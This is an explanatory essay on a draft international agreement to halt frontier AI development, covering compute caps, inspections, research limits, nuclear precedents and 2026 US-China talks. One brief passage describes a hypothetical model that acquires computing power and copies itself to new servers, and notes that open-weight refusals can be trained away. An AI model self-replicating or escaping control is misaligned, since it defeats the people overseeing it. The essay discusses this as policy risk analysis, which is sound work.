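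Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites are doing. The agreement would leave small training runs unrestricted and forbid the largest. For runs in between, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

If a state suspected a hidden site, it could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, with at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country. Members could answer a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

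The consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would give the agreement the least power over China and the United States, the two states most able to build a dangerous model. Inspecting a suspected site requires the whole council's approval, so each country could block an inspection on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting them run their own verification. Refusing an inspection would also be a warning sign.

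### Why the draft also limits research

Hardware limits wear out as software improves. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring, would take two years to reach the banned amount of training compute, assuming fast 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation. If better software divides the compute needed for a given ability by g each year, the same cluster could reach that ability after t years in

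training time = 2 years / gᵗ.

The table shows how long it would take for the training time to fall to 90 days.

| Yearly gain from software | Years until 16 H100s can do the run in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10× | 0.9 |
| 3× | 1.9 |
| 1.3× | 8 |
| 1.1× | 22 |

The draft is designed for a halt that could last for decades. With fixed limits, that would require software progress to slow from roughly 10× a year, the central estimate, to about 1.1×. The council could lower the limits instead, but inspectors already have little chance of finding clusters as small as 16 chips. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate cited in the draft, the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would shorten the two years to about 100 days.

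Barnett likewise expects governments to need some limits on research if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months. The draft would restrict four kinds:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

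The technical body would decide which projects in these fields to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or robots for a specific task, would remain unrestricted.

### Checking what researchers do

A research ban is easier to verify if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. American and Chinese officials could interview the most important researchers, track who employs them, and place auditors in organisations that used to build frontier models. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many of the best researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

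Monitoring training runs would provide a second check on forbidden research. If monitored runs were limited to methods on an approved list, an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done such research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. An international centre founded in 1994 did this for Soviet nuclear scientists, to keep them from selling their skills.

These checks would work much better against large projects than small ones. As the draft acknowledges, a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without being noticed. State secrecy is another obstacle, because a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of classified research too.

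### Scientific freedom

The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the hardware limits effective. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued *The Progressive* in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

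Cryptography is a closer and less encouraging parallel. The United States controlled its export as a munition until 1996, yet strong encryption spread around the world. Nuclear secrets began in government laboratories, whereas AI methods are already in public papers and in the products of thousands of companies. A ban could slow the spread of new methods but could not withdraw existing ones.

The exemption for particular uses would also be hard to apply. A better way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and officials would have to judge whether it would before anyone had tried it. It would help if scientists consented to the restrictions, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they agreed to forgo some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers would face a harder choice, because their employers' revenue depends on the work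 they would be giving up.

### AI systems that do research

Interviews and employment records are much less informative once AI systems do part of the research. A small team directing thousands of AI agents could do work that once needed a large staff, and it would be far less conspicuous. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training and left inference largely unrestricted because they thought that running existing models would not obviously help much towards superintelligence. That assumption now looks unsafe, because METR's researchers attribute most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in developing AI, although their estimate is subjective.

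An agreement signed now would therefore probably have to control some uses of existing models. This is much harder than detecting the training of a new model, because the forbidden work may look like ordinary programming. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. It also suggests designing models that refuse to help break international agreements. Designing such models seemed probably feasible in 2024 with a few years of work, given the models of the time, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

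Neither method would work for open-weight models. Copies already exist outside any monitored site, and someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. If open-weight models become good enough to do AI research by themselves, limits on human researchers will lose much of their value.

### Proposals that ask for less

Other proposals leave out some of the most intrusive measures. The table's entries come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who checked which measures each proposal contains.

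| Measure | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chips gathered in monitored sites | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tracking of chip production | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caps on chip production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite searches for hidden sites | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Licences for developers or users | No | No | Yes | Yes |
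| Monitoring of researchers' employment | Yes | No | No | No |

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* rely more on licensing. Licensing suits a government regulating companies that obey its laws, but a foreign government would have to trust the licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controlling supply almost as tightly as the Scher draft does, but none of their measures is designed to find hidden data centres.

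*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines its cap with more familiar diplomatic commitments. States would set up a hotline for AI emergencies, protect whistleblowers, share the benefits of safe AI and hold a review conference at least once a year. Plan A, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, would let declared AI projects continue.

A less demanding agreement would be easier to sign and could still work for a few years, particularly if it banned only training runs that need very large sites. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both propose bans of this kind. But without limits on research, dangerous runs would come to need less computing power, until they could be done at smaller sites that nobody was monitoring. These proposals are therefore better suited to a delay of a few years than to a halt of several decades.

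### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett considers 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | What governments could lose control through |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning; development of a dangerous model; release of such a model; release of a model that can survive without human help |
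| Difficult to reverse | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production; training across many sites; failure of research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

The losses in the top row all involve knowledge or trained models. Governments can look for missing chips, which also wear out or become obsolete, but they can't recall every copy of a file or make people forget a published method. A model that could obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers would be worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers using electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet to stop one, and doubts that even these would be enough.

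The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable. Methods for training across many sites are also published software, yet Barnett rates them as merely difficult to reverse. The less severe rating may be because governments can respond by setting tighter limits on small clusters.

Political refusal is in the reversible group because a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year, but by then a developer may have released a dangerous model. Barnett sees no clear sign that would warn governments before it was too late. He wants them to take less demanding steps early, which would keep a halt to AI development possible without imposing one. These include tracking chips, steering small buyers towards cloud services instead of their own hardware, and having companies report what their models can do.

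### Surveillance and concentrated power

The draft would give governments extensive powers over private companies and individual researchers. Officials could inspect training data, follow scientists' careers and punish forbidden work. In a country without independent courts, a government could easily turn these powers on its critics.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, but they consider the alternative more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their safeguards against abuse are narrow powers, shared control and transparency. The draft agreement also offers whistleblowers asylum abroad.

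This reply would persuade only someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who expects slower progress would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The reply also barely addresses power between states. The council could amend the agreement without other members' consent, and a state that left would remain open to attack if others had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as a provocation. The council would review each strike, but since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block criticism of its own strikes.

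A larger council would protect smaller states better but make urgent decisions harder. Under the draft, which prioritizes speed, the head of the technical body could tighten compute limits immediately in an emergency, and the change could stand for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

### What nuclear agreements can teach

Nuclear agreements are the best evidence that hostile states can accept inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. They weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites around the world.

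A long agreement is harder to sustain for chips than for nuclear material because the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss shrinks every year. Physics largely fixes how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so nuclear inspectors can look for roughly the same quantities for decades.

The draft agreement would also have to work better than nuclear agreements have. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The treaty is still widely considered a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many, so their agreement would have to prevent any from being built.

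Another difference is that AI inspections could expose commercial secrets. Inspectors could check the former missile factories from the gate, but AI inspectors would have to work inside data centres that serve banks, hospitals and competing AI companies. The draft's exit rule also goes beyond the precedents its authors found, since a departing state would have to give up equipment worth many billions of dollars. North Korea kept its nuclear programme after leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite the sanctions that followed.

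### Whose consent each part needs

The United States and China would have to accept every part of the agreement. Some parts also depend on particular other countries:

| Part | Other states whose consent matters most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in declared sites | States with large data centres, such as Malaysia | They control access to the buildings |
| Tracked production | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | They are home to TSMC, the main memory makers, ASML and other toolmakers |
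| Checks on use | Every state with a declared site | Foreign inspectors would work there |
| Research limits | Any state that could attract AI researchers | A ban elsewhere could drive researchers there |
| UN sanctions | Russia, Britain and France | Each can veto them in the Security Council |

Taiwan's position is especially delicate because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC, Taiwan's most important company. But the technical body would have to pass all its information to both council members, so China would receive data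 on TSMC's output.

Leaving countries out would limit how long an agreement could last. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### How denial complicates shared monitoring

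The draft also uses denial, but only against states that refuse to join or that leave, whereas American export controls apply to China whatever it agrees to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that such controls can help a later agreement, because keeping AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose consent matters. With a secure lead, the United States might be able to regulate the most advanced AI at home for a while without an agreement, but a lead of about six months is too short to rely on for that.

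US export controls give China reasons to distrust shared monitoring. A complete register of chips would require China to tell the United States where its smuggled chips are. American officials could use lists of data centres and their customers to tighten those controls as well as to verify an agreement. China would probably want an amnesty for chips it already has, and a promise that nobody would use its declarations to enforce trade restrictions.

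The draft's limits on research would also preserve China's disadvantage in chipmaking. They cover advances in chip design and manufacturing, so China would have to stop trying to catch up with TSMC and ASML. The United States could also veto China's purchases of foreign chipmaking machines. In return, China could normally buy the best chips. That may not be enough to persuade China, since Beijing has already discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 to build up its own industry. The United States would give up its lead in AI models, a drawback the draft acknowledges.

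Barnett suggests that governments should allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept inspections later. With China, this could mean offering access to chips and machines in exchange for monitoring, instead of denying access. But each side would have to give something up before it could be sure the other would keep the agreement. China would have to slow its push for independence in chipmaking, and the United States would have to sell equipment that it could not take back if China later refused inspections.

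### Pace, halt or stay ahead

Amodei would slow AI development without stopping it, keep chips from China and leave a worldwide agreement until last, because he thinks a wide lead would give developers time to make their models safe. MIRI doesn't think any country could use a lead safely. Its *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, so MIRI wants China in the agreement from the beginning.

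They also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Some developers hope that AI systems will soon do much of that research, in which case a short slowdown could be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that systems capable of solving the safety problem may already be dangerous, and that even a five-year pause might be too short. They would lift the restrictions only after safety researchers had built a record of success over several years.

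The Trump administration prioritizes staying ahead in AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also opposed sharing technology with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American companies at the frontier are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models.

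On 19 November, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide regulation. But he then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He would oppose any that destroyed trillions of dollars in value. His position seems to leave room for limited arrangements with China but not for a global regulator or a halt.

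China's government speaks more readily of cooperation but opposes the chip controls. In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries had just objected to the American rule on remote access to chips. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. China has also formed AI partnerships with 28 other nations, mostly in the Global South. Xi's support for human control did not commit China to accepting foreign inspectors or a limit on training.

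### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments planned to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

At their Washington summit in September, the U.S. and Chinese leaders established a dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical and commit both sides to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still used the term "AI".

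The governments still had to decide which incidents the channel would cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other. He says each government would first need its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two governments would have to agree on when to notify each other. Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent accidents.

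In early November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared test methods would help lay the groundwork for an agreement, but they would not give either country access to the other's models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This goes further than a 2024 understanding that covered nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because the commitment concerns how commanders use software, which doesn't change the number or location of chips. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets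 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

The agreements they announced set no limits on training or chips and did not provide for inspections. The chip dispute continued alongside the talks. Washington issued its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent defends the tighter restrictions and says the H200 remains the best Nvidia chip China can buy.

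The Scher draft includes a gradual path to a full agreement, and the results of 2026 match some of its early steps. The path starts with a joint declaration on forbidden uses of AI, followed by secure communication channels. The United States and China would then tell each other about their most consequential AI systems, the location and capacity of their data centres, and large training runs before they begin. Negotiations on binding limits would come only after that.

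Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Exchanging data-centre locations would test whether he is right. Both governments could begin with the largest sites, revealing little because satellites can already find most of them. Each could then compare the other's list with its own intelligence.
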